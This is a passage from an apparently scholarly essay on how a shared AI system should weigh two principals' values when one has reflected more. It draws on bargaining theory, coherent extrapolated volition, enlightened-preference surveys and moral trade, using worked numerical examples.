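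Marital agreements show why advice alone may not be enough. In Australia, a financial agreement between spouses generally binds them only if each has had independent legal advice. In *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), a woman had moved to Australia to marry a wealthy property developer, who told her shortly before the wedding that it would not go ahead unless she signed an agreement. She signed against her lawyer's advice, and signed a similar agreement after the wedding. She understood that the terms were bad but felt unable to refuse them. The High Court set both agreements aside because of the pressure she had been under.

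In the English case *Radmacher v Granatino* (2010), by contrast, the UK Supreme Court gave decisive weight to an agreement that the husband, a banker, had signed without independent advice. It did so because he had understood what the agreement meant and could have taken advice.

The judges in both cases considered what the person was able to do, not just whether they had received advice. The wife in the Australian case had been advised but wasn't free to act on the advice. The husband in the English case had the necessary understanding without it. If an epidemic has filled Ben's clinics and he needs money by Friday, an AI system that tells him to reject Ada's terms will leave him no freer to do so than the wife was. To be on equal terms with Ada, he needs emergency funding so that he can afford to refuse.

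At United Nations climate conferences, many meetings run at the same time, and a small country may have only a few delegates. A voluntary trust fund helps pay for delegates from poorer countries to attend, but each delegate can still be in only one meeting at a time. Small island states also work together through the Alliance of Small Island States, which lets them share expertise and negotiate joint positions.

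Even so, they can be absent when a decision is adopted. At the Dubai conference in December 2023, the president declared the main decision adopted while the alliance's negotiators were still outside the room coordinating their position. Anne Rasmussen of Samoa, their lead negotiator, told the meeting that the small island states had not been there, but the decision stood.

AI tools could help such delegations by comparing drafts overnight or translating a proposal within minutes. These tools would have done little for the island states in Dubai, which already knew their position and needed the chair to wait. Ada and Ben should therefore agree that the shared AI will wait to adopt new terms while either side is still consulting its own people, up to a fixed time limit.

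### Holding Ada back

A developer could achieve parity by taking away Ada's AI system and giving Ben nothing, which would cost less. Philosophers call this levelling down, and they usually object that it makes one person worse off and nobody better off.

This is a fair objection to limits on Ada's reflection. If she is right about herons, stopping her would only have kept everyone ignorant for longer. The objection is weaker for bargaining, because every unit a better negotiating agent wins her comes from Ben. A limit there leaves him better off, so it isn't levelling down. Ada and Ben could agree to negotiate through identical agents and still each think with whatever system they like.

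But Ada can't forget what she learned in her month, and she could have her stronger system write the instructions for the weaker one. A ban on doing so would be hard to enforce. *Agentic Inequality* also warns that caps on agents' power could hold back innovation, and a cap broad enough to stop Ada from cheating might also keep her from doing useful work.

Sharing what Ada found would often be better. She can't free up the evenings that Ben's people spend at work, but she can copy her notes with almost no effort. She could hand over the arguments that changed her mind, the objections she couldn't answer and a record of what she asked her system. Ben might then cover in a week what took her a month. He would still need some independent help, because her notes would steer him towards her line of reasoning, and she may never have thought of his questions about illness.

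### If Ben won't reflect

If the talks can't start until Ben has reflected, he can prevent them by never reflecting. He would be tempted to do this whenever the old terms suited him, and the herons could lose their marsh while he put it off.

Defenders of parity can avoid giving Ben this veto by requiring only that he gets a real chance to reflect. Rawls's principle allows this, since it compares people who are similarly motivated. If Ben has the time, money and help he needs but spends the month fishing instead, he can't complain that Ada is better prepared.

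It can be hard to tell whether a chance was real. Martikainen asks when staying on the sofa is a free choice and when it is a sign of political poverty. Some people are content to let others deal with politics, while some are angry about how things are going but have concluded that nothing they say will matter. Both may ignore Ada's offer of a free AI subscription, and an observer could not tell them apart by that alone.

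Ada and Ben could find out more by improving the offer. They could pay people for their time, let them choose their own advisers and show them a decision that changed because someone on Ben's side objected. People who had given up might then accept, while those who were content would probably still decline. *Agentic Inequality* notes that some people avoid agents for ethical or practical reasons, so the offer should include human advisers for anyone who refuses to discuss their values with a machine.

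Ada could abuse the rule too. If Ben must match her current level of preparation, she can keep reflecting and call him unprepared whenever he wants to change something. The benchmark should therefore be the help she had received by the day she asked to renegotiate.

The rule could also trap the person it is supposed to protect. Suppose the old agreement had given Ben only 40 units and he wanted to reopen it. Ada could answer that he hasn't reflected enough to do so. Only the less prepared side should be able to demand a delay, and it should be free to go ahead without one. A waiver that Ben signs because he can't wait shouldn't count, for the same reason that the wife's signature didn't count in *Thorne v Kennedy*.

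### Telling when the gap has closed

Even willing principals may disagree about whether they have reached parity. As Martikainen explains, Knight and Johnson saw this as a serious difficulty for their own ideal. Effective participation should show up as influence on the outcome, but people who deliberate honestly sometimes change their minds. If Ben comes to support wetlands, he may have heard a good argument or been outmatched, and the final agreement would look the same either way.

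Bohman answered by judging the quality of participation instead of the result. Ben could ask whether his side was able to put subjects on the agenda, whether Ada had to respond to its objections, and which side carried more of the burden of taking part. If only Ada made proposals, the negotiation would fail this test even if it ended in an even split.

Simple statistics may not settle whether access is becoming more unequal, because the answer can depend on the measure. In the Microsoft estimates, the gap between the Global North and South grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of more than a quarter. But the North's rate was 1.75 times the South's at the start of that period and 1.78 times at the end. Ada could say that the relative gap has barely moved, and Ben could say that he is falling further behind, so they need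 to choose a measure before they see the numbers.

*Agentic Inequality* suggests comparing free and premium agents on the same tasks, and measuring how agents of different strength do against each other in controlled contests. Ada and Ben could run a trial negotiation over an imaginary budget, then repeat it with their agents swapped. If whoever has Ada's agent does better each time, the agents are unequal. This would test the bargaining tools well, but it wouldn't show whether Ben's people understand their own values as well as Ada's people understand theirs. For that, the best anyone can do may be to follow the European Court, whose judges ask only whether one side was at a substantial disadvantage and don't try to measure exact equality.

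### One adviser for both sides

The simplest way to equalise quality is to give Ada and Ben the same model. This would probably be Ada's, since hers is better, and it had already helped to change her mind. If its answers lean towards animals, Ben may come to share her view within a month, which would end the dispute.

A calculation shows how much their agreement would be worth as evidence. Suppose that herons are as likely to matter as not, and that each principal's opinion after reflection has a 65% chance of being right. If they reflect independently and agree, the chance that they are right is:

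0.65² / (0.65² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.78

If they both adopt the opinion of the same model, and that opinion is right 65% of the time, the chance that they are right is still 65%. Ben's agreement adds no evidence, because he was certain to agree with Ada. Equal inputs would have made the talks look fairer but removed the best check on her conclusion.

Ben could use a different model of similar quality to Ada's, much as each side in a lawsuit hires its own lawyer. Models trained on similar data may share some leanings, so it would also help him to talk to people, including some who have never used AI to think about the question. He might end up with slightly worse help than Ada, and some defenders of parity would object to that, but it could still be better for him than using a model that shares the leanings of Ada's model.

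Each side could then spend a week with the other's model to learn more about where their disagreement comes from. If Ada started to doubt her view of herons while using Ben's model, and Ben started to share it while using hers, they would have reason to suspect that much of the persuasion came from the models.

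## The view that the AI should estimate what everyone would think after reflection

Preparing Ben properly could take months, and whoever prepares him may also influence him. The shared AI could avoid the wait by estimating what Ada and Ben would each want after thinking carefully for a long time, and acting on those estimates. If this worked, Ada would gain nothing by starting early and Ben wouldn't be disadvantaged by working nights, because the AI would assume the same depth of reflection for both.

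### The same extrapolation for everyone

The best-known version of this idea is a goal for a far more powerful AI that acts for all of humanity. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. A helpful person who knew this wouldn't just hand him box A, since Fred would ask for box B if he knew the diamond was there.

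In Yudkowsky's plan, the AI would estimate what each living person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the person they wish to be, and had developed further alongside everyone else. It would then act where these estimates agree. He offered the plan as provisional and said he might scrap it the next year.

The AI would apply the same process to everyone and give nobody extra weight for starting out wiser. One questioner suggested that a few people might already hold the goals most people would reach later. Yudkowsky replied that he strongly disliked weighting people by wisdom, because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". If even the best people aren't good enough and the AI has to extrapolate them too, he saw no reason not to extrapolate everyone. He also thought the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else.

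So Ada gets no extra weight for her month of reflection. The AI must also estimate what she would think after reflecting further. If another year would lead her to believe that herons matter less than she now thinks, the AI would act on that, however sure she is today.

Yudkowsky grades an estimate by its distance, meaning how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. At a short distance, Ben would agree as soon as he heard the explanation, as he might about shade trees and heatwaves. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. The AI should do less based on a more distant estimate, though even a distant one can be a good reason to stop something.

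### When the estimates still disagree

Ada and Ben might want different things even after ideal reflection, and calling the plan "coherent" doesn't imply that they would agree. In a remark quoted in Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky says the AI should act only on the parts of people's wishes that cohere, and keep acceptable options open elsewhere. Coherence also depends on how strongly and clearly people want something, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a firm one held by 10%.

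Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the plan, applies this to animals. It predicts that few people would gain much from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly objected could prevent it. The animals get no votes, so the people who object must use some of their own influence to protect them. That influence might be enough to stop people hurting herons for fun, but it is less likely to settle the dispute over the marsh, because Ben wants the land for patients and may want it as strongly as Ada does.

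Keeping options open wouldn't be neutral there either. The AI could build the clinic next year if it waits, but it couldn't easily restore the marsh after draining it, so it would leave the marsh alone, as Ada wants. Ben could object that some of his patients won't live until next year.

The AI can't postpone the yearly budget, so it still needs a bargaining rule. Under Nash's rule, the funding for Ben's clinics depends on what the AI predicts he would value after reflection. He gets 33 units if it predicts that he would keep his square-root utility, 50 if it predicts that he would come to value every unit equally, as Ada does, and 41 if it considers the two equally likely and averages the two utilities.

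The AI also needs value weights. Arbital gives all living people equal weight, but one reader objected that a rich person might propose weights based on current influence, and a traditionalist might want to include the dead. Extrapolation can't be used to choose between these proposals, because it requires first deciding whose views to extrapolate. Arbital also suggests letting the people who contributed to the AI approve or reject the final result, with more say for those who contributed more. If Ada's side had paid for most of the shared AI, this safeguard would give her most of the power to veto the result.

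### Simulating an informed public

Political scientists have long used opinion surveys to make a modest version of this estimate. They call the result enlightened preferences, the opinions people would probably hold if they knew more about politics.

The researchers first measure how much each respondent knows and record characteristics such as age, income and education. They then fit a statistical model that relates opinions to knowledge and these characteristics, letting the effect of knowledge vary between groups. Finally, they use the model to predict what each person would think with the highest level of knowledge and everything else about them unchanged.

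Suppose a survey asks whether to protect the marsh and scores each respondent's knowledge from 0 to 1. Half the respondents live in a city and half in villages. In the city, support rises from 50% among people who score 0 to 60% among those who score 1. In the villages, it falls from 60% to 30%, perhaps because well-informed villagers know how far away the nearest clinic is.

| Group | Average knowledge | Actual support | Predicted support at full knowledge |
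|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.8 | 58% | 60% |
| Villages | 0.2 | 54% | 30% |
| Everyone | 0.5 | 56% | 45% |

A majority supports protection now, but the model predicts that an informed public would oppose it. Asking only the best-informed people would have given a different answer, because most of them live in the city. The method still counts villagers as half of the population and estimates what they would think if they were informed, which is why it might appeal to Ben.

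The political scientist Bartels used such a model to simulate how fully informed voters would have voted in the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. On average, a voter's actual probability of choosing a candidate differed from the simulated one by about ten percentage points. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but not all. Presidents running for re-election did almost five points better than in the simulation, and Democrats almost two points better. In *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels later put the average gap between actual and simulated results at three points, enough to swing a close election.

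Policy opinions show gaps too. Althaus, in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, concludes that the uneven spread of knowledge can make polls reflect some groups' opinions more than others'. Well-informed Americans tend to be richer and older, are more likely to be white and male, and answer more survey questions. In simulations based on surveys from 1988 and 1992, the actual public looked more progressive than the simulated informed public on some issues and more conservative on others.

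These gaps depend on the model. In later simulations of presidential elections that included turnout, knowledge mainly made people more likely to vote and strengthened their existing leanings. The few who switched sides largely cancelled each other out.

The prediction is also least reliable for people like Ben. Average knowledge in the villages is 0.2, so a survey may include hardly any well-informed villagers, and the model has to extrapolate beyond most of its data. Suppose the true trend were half as steep, with actual support still at 54%. Support at full knowledge would then be 42% in the villages and 51% overall, and the majority would favour protection again. The few informed villagers may also be unrepresentative, since people who already love herons may be more likely to read a lot about marshes.

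Knowledgeable people can also be biased. Bartels notes that in a 1988 survey, most strong Democrats said that inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. Such errors are often most common among people who do well on factual questions about politics, perhaps because they pay the most attention to what their own side's leaders say. A model built on these people would attribute their errors to everyone it simulated. Similarly, if Ben's forecast were based on people who had reflected with a popular AI system, it could reproduce that system's leanings.

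### Predicting one person's judgment

An AI can predict what Ben would think from his own words rather than from surveys of people like him, since he may not be typical of them. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published tests of the Habermas Machine, a system that helps small groups find common ground. Each person writes a short opinion, for instance on whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second, the personalised reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.

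The system then simulates an election, using the predicted rankings as votes. People rank the winning statements and criticise the favourite, and the system writes new drafts in response. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed. They also report that a small, older reward model trained on people's real rankings worked better than a much larger general-purpose model.

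Tessler and colleagues argue that for the election to be fair, the reward model must be equally accurate for everyone and work reasonably well for each person. They warn that it may do worse for under-represented groups, people who struggle to express their views, and people most comfortable in non-standard English or another language, but they give no error rates by group. The system did as well with a representative British sample as with the volunteers recruited earlier, though overall results can be good even when predictions for a few people are bad. Tessler and colleagues call for tests on particular groups.

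Predicting some people's views more accurately than others' can shift power as much as giving them unequal weights. Suppose the shared AI faces 100 choices between two options, and Ada and Ben would disagree about every one after reflection. The AI predicts which option each would choose. If the two predictions match, it picks that option, and otherwise it tosses a coin. It is right about Ada 90% of the time and about Ben 70%, and its errors are independent. On average, Ada gets her choice 60 times and Ben gets his 40 times.

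On average, the AI will wrongly predict that Ben agrees with Ada in 27 cases (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27) and that Ada agrees with Ben in 7 (0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07). Coin tosses decide the other 66, and each side wins 33 of them. Ada gets her way 60 times and Ben 40, although their votes count equally. If the AI were right about each of them 70% of the time, they would win 50 each. An AI that was right only half the time about both would also be fair in this sense, but its predictions would be worthless, so a minimum level of accuracy matters too.

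The AI will probably forecast Ada's views more accurately than Ben's, because it can ask Ada what a month of reflection led her to think but has to guess what Ben would think. Its evidence about how reflection changes people would also have to come from those who have already reflected, and most of them may resemble Ada. So earlier reflectors could keep some of the advantage that this view is meant to remove.

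The Habermas Machine also has an easier task. It predicts how people with their present opinions will judge statements, and they can show that a prediction was wrong by ranking the statements themselves a few minutes later. Ben can't say what he would think after a year of reflection, so he can't correct a forecast of it this way.

### Many possible Bens

Even perfect prediction would require specifying which kind of reflection to predict. *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines the theory that what is valuable for someone is whatever an idealised version of them would value. Idealising a person with one clear goal, such as making paperclips, would be easy, because they would keep the goal and get better information. But people's values are complicated and often conflict, so what they end up valuing depends partly on how they are idealised.

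Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to her could see reading it as part of full reflection or as a kind of brainwashing, and no further fact about the book determines which is right. The order of experiences may also matter, even when the information is the same. Ben might become devoted to wild animals if he studied them before spending a winter on a hospital ward, but stay devoted to clinics if he spent the winter on the ward first.

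Giving the idealised person every fact doesn't solve the problem. Carlsmith pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who prefers intricate patterns of light to a field of happy puppies and can't explain why in terms the real Carlsmith understands. He isn't sure he should trust this being.

Another option is to let each person choose how the AI should idealise them. Yudkowsky does this in part, by counting people's wishes about the kind of person they want to be. But Ben may have conflicting wishes about that too, or may choose badly. The AI can't work out what method an idealised Ben would choose unless it already has a method for idealising him. The idealised Ben's approval of the method doesn't help much either, because effective brainwashing also leaves people glad it happened.

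Carlsmith accepts that the problem has limits. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend his life eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake even if no single version is authoritative. Likewise, if nearly every reflective version of Ben would refuse to pollute the village's river, the AI has good reason to think Ben would regret doing it.

The marsh is harder, because some versions of Ben may want to build on it and others may not. A developer who favoured Ada could keep trying methods until one produced a Ben who agreed with her. Yudkowsky calls this gerrymandering and thinks that programmers should get about three attempts at most. Three may still be enough, because if each method independently had an even chance of favouring Ada, at least one would do so seven times out of eight.

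### A forecast can't consent

Even if the method were uncontroversial and the forecast certain to be right, Ben could still object that he never agreed to let a forecast represent him. Predicting that he would give up the marsh is different from getting his agreement. Similarly, a shop can't charge a customer for a coat she hasn't agreed to buy, even if it knows for certain that she would like it.

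We accept such predictions for people who can't decide for themselves. For example, relatives and doctors often try to work out what an unconscious patient would have chosen. But Ben can decide for himself, and the AI can ask him.

He also can't dismiss a forecast of himself the way he could dismiss a lawyer. The AI can treat any protest as a sign that he hasn't reflected enough, so nothing he says would count against the forecast. This is close to Lafont's fear of citizens being dominated by their better selves.

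Yudkowsky shares some of this worry. He says that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, other people should accept his answer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to know Fred's real wishes over his protests. His reasons are that people are bad at such predictions and too fond of interfering in one another's lives. He thinks a very powerful AI needs different precautions, because one that simply obeyed could grant a wish that killed the person who made it. That danger is a good reason to let a forecast block a catastrophe, but a weaker reason to let one decide where Ben builds a clinic.

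Ben could agree to the method before the AI produces a forecast. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to measure it. It adds that such agreement is easier before anyone knows the answer. But Ada already has a good idea of how reflection changes her views, so if she recommends a method, Ben should ask whether she expects it to favour her.

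### A forecast that Ben can reject

The AI could show Ben its forecast and leave the decision to him. Yudkowsky thinks an extrapolated volition has no moral authority, and that he would have no duty to change his opinions to match it. But he would rather the AI didn't argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they might stop working out their own philosophies and just ask the AI what they would conclude.

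Tessler and colleagues suggest that their less ambitious kind of system could show people its predictions while they deliberate, let them correct those predictions, and ask questions when it is unsure. If the AI predicted that Ben would accept a clinic ten miles from the marsh, he could reply that no buses run there in winter. His reply would improve the prediction, and Ben might notice that he cares more about access than about the site.

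He could also accept a forecast just because it sounds authoritative. To guard against this, he could write down his own view first, then ask the AI for several forecasts based on different kinds of reflection, with the reasons for each. Carlsmith comes to treat his own idealised selves in roughly this way, as advisers he may choose to follow.

If forecasts are only advisory, Ada's head start still matters, because she has already reflected and Ben has only a prediction of what he would conclude. The old agreement would have to stay in force until he decided. But a good forecast could save him time by identifying the questions most likely to change his mind. The AI could also warn him before he signed that most people in his position had rejected similar terms after a month's thought. He could ignore the warning, and a false alarm would only delay him.

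Ada and Ben could test how far to trust such advice by having the AI record its forecasts before some of their people reflect, then comparing the forecasts with what those people later think. If the AI were right about 18 of 20 people on Ada's side and 14 of 20 on Ben's, the difference could easily be chance. With 200 people on each side, being right about 180 of Ada's and 140 of Ben's would be strong evidence that it forecasts Ada's side more accurately. Ben would then have good reason not to let the forecasts decide anything for him.

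## The view that weights should move only on terms agreed in advance

Ben may not want a forecast used in place of his own views, but he can state those views himself. On the contractual view, the weights may change if Ada and Ben chose the rule for changing them before either knew who would reflect first. Without such a rule, the weights may change only if the person whose values would count for less consents and is in a position to refuse. Nobody has to prove that Ada's new values are better or that Ben has thought for long enough.

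This view allows terms that the others would reject. Ada and Ben could agree that whoever reflects first gets 60% of the weight for five years. If Ada then reflected first, Ben would lose ten units a year, but he would have no complaint against her, because he had the same chance of gaining them.

The timing matters because people judge a rule differently once they know whether it helps or hurts them. Someone who cuts a cake without knowing which slice she will get has good reason to cut it evenly. Rawls made a similar idea famous as the veil of ignorance.

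### A contract with branches

A moral parliament also has to decide how far ahead to bargain. If the delegates bargain afresh over each decision, they miss swaps across time. Ada's delegates might give up this year's marsh plots in exchange for next year's, but next year's parliament wouldn't have to honour the deal. Settling everything at one sitting allows such swaps, but then the delegates can't respond when somebody learns something new about ethics. A participant in a forum discussion suggested that the delegates could bargain over complete policies, with a branch for every way the credences might change, weighted by its probability.

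Ada and Ben could write branches too. For example, they could agree that if Ada comes to care about wild animals and Ben's views stay the same, she gets the marsh and he gets 55 units. Each could accept less in the branches where they expect to need little, in return for more where they expect to need a lot.

A contract that covered every case would need too many branches. Suppose that each year the value each side places on further units may rise, fall or stay the same. That makes nine combinations a year and about 3.5 billion possible histories over ten years. The two sides also can't write branches for values that nobody has thought of yet, and before her month Ada might never have thought of herons as having interests. A workable contract would have to rely on general rules about when talks may reopen, which formula applies and how long the result lasts.

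### Four rules over ten years

Suppose the contract divides 100 units a year between two principals, Ada and Ben, for ten years. Both start with square-root utilities and an even split. Ada reflects at once and comes to value every unit equally, while Ben reflects a year later. Whenever they renegotiate, they use the Nash bargaining solution, which gives Ada 66.7 units a year as long as only her utility has changed.

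| Rule | Ada's total if Ben also comes to value every unit equally | Ada's total if Ben's utility becomes the fourth root |
|---|---|---|
| The division stays frozen at half each | 500 | 500 |
| Talks reopen once, after Ada reflects, and the result is final | 667 | 667 |
| Talks reopen after Ada reflects and again after Ben does | 517 | 787 |
| Talks reopen only when both have reflected | 500 | 770 |

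In the middle column, Ben's reflection restores the even split. If talks can reopen a second time, Ada gets 66.7 units in the first year and 50 in each of the other nine, so her head start gives her 17 extra units. If the first result is final, her head start gives her 167 extra units. Ben should therefore care more about whether he can reopen the talks later than about whether Ada may open them now.

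Ben can't know which column he is in when he signs, and the opposite advice applies in the last one. In that column, he concludes that a few excellent clinics would do most of what he wants, and his exponent falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Ada's share under Nash's rule becomes 80%, so Ben would have been better off if the first result had been final. Waiting until both have reflected doesn't give them equal shares either, because equal reflection has led them to want different things.

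### Choosing before anyone has reflected

In another version of the case, neither party has reflected yet, and each is equally likely to reflect first. Whoever does will come to value every unit equally, while the other's value remains, for now, the square root of the number of units. They must choose between freezing the division and reopening it once and making the result permanent.

Today, both value a share of the budget at its square root, so half is worth 0.707. Going first would bring two thirds, worth 0.816, and going second one third, worth 0.577. The average is 0.697, so both prefer the freeze. Reopening gives neither more units on average, and it adds a risk that people with diminishing returns dislike.

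But the one who reflects first will then value shares of the budget differently. She will value two thirds of it at 0.667 and half at 0.5, while the other will still value one third at 0.577 and half at 0.707. By the values each will hold when talks reopen, reopening averages 0.622 and the freeze 0.604, so both should prefer reopening. They would do slightly better still, averaging 0.625, if the first reflector got three quarters of the budget, which is the division that came from adding their scaled utilities with equal weights.

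The case for reopening is weaker than it looks because it depends on the two parties valuing units differently. If the second party to reflect also comes to value every unit equally, an even chance of two thirds or one third is worth exactly as much as a certain half, so the gamble no longer benefits either of them.

It also depends on Ada and Ben having roughly even chances of going first. By the values Ben will hold when talks reopen, he gains 0.167 if he goes first and loses 0.130 if he goes second, so he should accept only if his chance of going first is at least 44%. His chance is probably lower, because Ada's AI system is stronger and his people work nights. Unequal access can therefore give Ben reason to reject the contract before anyone has reflected. Drawing lots for the better system before they sign would help, as would giving Ben a larger share if he goes second.

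In the original story, Ada and Ben signed no such agreement before her month. Ada might argue that they should act as if they had, since they would have agreed to it. The forum post *Beyond Astronomical Waste* describes a similar argument that utilitarians should once have agreed to trade influence in our universe for influence in universes with far more resources, so perhaps they should now act as if they had. The post notes that this may not convince a utilitarian.

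The argument is harder to accept between two people. Ada would in effect be telling Ben that last month he would have agreed to toss a coin for his clinic, and that she would have won, even though he never had a chance of winning hers. So she needs his actual consent for this round. They can still write a contract for the next round, covering questions neither has considered yet.

### Whose values should choose the rule

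Freezing the weights is better by today's values, but reopening them is better by later ones, so Ada and Ben have to decide which values should count. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) studies the same problem for one person. Pettigrew had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, partly because he expected parenthood to change what he valued.

Pettigrew treats a person as a corporation of past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. The present self uses its current beliefs to judge what will happen, but a weighted average of all the selves' values to judge how good that would be. A self may deserve more weight if it shares the present self's values, or its memories and ways of thinking, or if it made sacrifices that benefit the present self. If the old Ada gave up years of holidays to pay for the AI system, the new Ada owes some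 weight to the old Ada's love of lawns.

On the figures above, the freeze beats reopening only if the present selves get more than about 64% of the weight. This threshold assumes the whole budget is worth the same to each self, which is itself a choice about how to compare them. Pettigrew's method favours selves who resemble the present one, so it gives today's Ada and Ben a strong claim. But he thinks rationality leaves the exact weights open, and here a small change in them can reverse the decision.

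Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that this limits the theory's practical use. In the published book, Fernando can irrevocably join a pension scheme that will give a tenth of his pension to charity. He likes the idea now but knows that in retirement he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign. Burri invents Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will want to give to charity later. The reasoning that favoured Fernando's present self implies that she should choose the portraits, but Burri thinks she could reasonably give her later self more weight because its values are morally better.

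Ada could say the same about selves who have reflected, and so prefer reopening. That argument assumes that reflection improves people's values, and a contract is attractive partly because nobody has to prove that.

She might also argue that whoever goes first will be glad of a rule that rewarded going first. Pettigrew rejects this kind of reasoning, using an example of two menus. On the first, the diner takes a pill that makes him love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then gets the sorbet. On the second, he takes a pill that makes him hate both, the sorbet slightly more, and then gets the ice cream. If he picks the second menu, he will be glad he got the ice cream rather than the sorbet, but he would have enjoyed the first menu far more. He should compare how he would feel about each dessert after taking the pill that comes with it. Likewise, being glad of a rule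 afterwards is weak evidence for it if the rule helped to produce the values that make someone glad of it.

### Hurrying, pretending and refusing

Ada and Ben will respond to whatever rule they choose. If the first reopening is final, whoever reflects first gets 667 units over ten years and the other gets 333. Each would want to finish before the other, and might skip the objections that take longest to think through. If talks reopen after the second person reflects and both come to value every unit equally, the difference between their totals shrinks to 33 units. If talks can't reopen until both have reflected, the difference disappears, but either can block the talks by never reflecting.

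Pretending to have reflected is quicker than reflecting in a hurry. Ben could announce that he too now values every clinic as much as the first, and nobody could check. Crawford and Varian (1979) studied such claims in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. They assumed that two sides are dividing a single good, that everyone knows both want more of it, and that neither may claim later units are worth more than earlier ones. Under Nash's rule, each side then does best to claim that it values all units equally, whatever the other claims, so they divide the good equally.

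*Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) gives an example in which honest bargainers would get one third and two thirds, as Ben and Ada would. When both make the claims that benefit them most, each gets half. The formula treats Ben's false claim the same as Ada's true one, so a contract based on Nash's rule would penalise Ben for admitting that he hasn't changed his mind.

Gómez also considers bolder claims. Ada might say that herons need one large wetland, so 75 units would achieve only half as much as 100. Nash's rule guarantees each party at least half of the utility it claims to get from the whole budget, so any deal must now give her at least 75 units. In Gómez's model, if no split can satisfy both sides' claims, a coin toss gives everything to one of them. The toss and the 25 units Ada has left him are each worth 0.5 to Ben, so he gains nothing by resisting.

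Ben could instead have committed first and held Ada to 50. Gómez finds that any division between these two outcomes can result, and that whoever makes a credible commitment first can choose among them. Ada and Ben would then race to commit first rather than to finish reflecting.

Misreporting can do less damage when there are several kinds of resource. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, describes a result by Joel Sobel that covers many two-party bargaining rules, including Nash's. Each side can lie about which goods it prefers and how quickly it has enough of them. If both claim a constant value for each further unit of a good, and neither could do better by changing its claim, they get what a market would have given them from equal starting shares of everything. Ada and Ben could reach the same outcome more simply by dividing the marsh and roadside plots equally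 and then trading.

A party can also gain by refusing to reflect. Suppose Ada has reflected, talks can reopen at any time, and Ben suspects that a month of thought would leave him content with a few excellent clinics. He keeps 33.3 units a year if he doesn't reflect, but gets only 20 if he does. The value of his budget would then fall from 0.577 to 0.447 by his current values, so he would rather not reflect. But 20 units would be worth 0.669 by his new values, so he would be happier with the smaller budget than he is now with the larger one.

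Under Pettigrew's method, Ben should reflect unless his present self has more than about 41% of the weight. But Ben represents a group, and becoming easier to satisfy doesn't make his patients healthier. They may have good reason to hope he refuses to reflect, at least until the contract ensures that his conclusions can't reduce his budget.

People may avoid reflection even when no budget depends on it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, considers the theory that believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motive not to do it. If that is true, people may prefer not to learn moral facts that would lead them to act against their own interests. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this may be why people dislike lectures about how much they should give to charity. Ben may avoid Ada's films of dying herons for the same reason.

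### Moral trade

A guaranteed half for each side would remove much of the reward for hurrying, pretending or refusing. Ada could still act on her new values by trading with Ben. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote about such exchanges in his 2015 article *Moral Trade*. In Forethought's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it. Neither has to persuade the other or show that their cause matters more.

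Trade works best when people care about different things. Ada and Ben might even find a project that serves two purposes, such as a reed bed that shelters herons and cleans a clinic's wastewater. Forethought calls such projects hybrid goods.

People with similar values can have less to trade. Two people who both care about worship but follow different gods may gain more from dealing with an environmentalist than with each other, because no act of worship serves both gods. Similarly, if reflection led Ben to care about wildlife as Ada does, but he cared about the wading birds in the marsh she wanted to flood for fish, the two could have less to trade than before, even though their values had become more alike.

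Ada has a reason to trade before Ben reflects, and he has a reason to wait. With square-root utility, 25 units give him half his maximum, but once he values every unit equally, he needs 50. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar point about Nash bargaining, which can satisfy many people with few resources now but may not once they are rich and want ever more of something. They also think reflection with very advanced AI could make such open-ended values more common, so the gains from trade could shrink as reflection spreads. They are discussing the division of whole galaxies, though, and the problem may never arise for a town's clinics and parks.

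New values can also make a person easier to threaten. Forethought imagines Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatening to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her what she wants. Whether or not Bob gives in, he may think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Before her month, Ada would have had little to lose if Ben had threatened to drain the marsh. Now he could demand ten units a year to leave it alone, even if he had never planned to build there.

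The contract has to distinguish an offer from a threat. Ben may fairly ask for compensation if he gives up a clinic he needs, but not if he drops a plan he invented in order to be compensated. A public list of each side's projects, drawn up before anyone reflects, would give them a baseline, though it wouldn't cover projects that become necessary later. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that it would last. Without some protection against threats, Ada would have a reason to hide what she cares about, which would make it hard for her and Ben to trade.

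### Selling what one has learned

Ada may have learned things that Ben wants to know, and he could trade some of his weight for them, an exchange that Critch and Russell suggest for future agreements. Such trades could also help Ada and Ben reach the settled, mutually known beliefs that the theorem about bets assumes.

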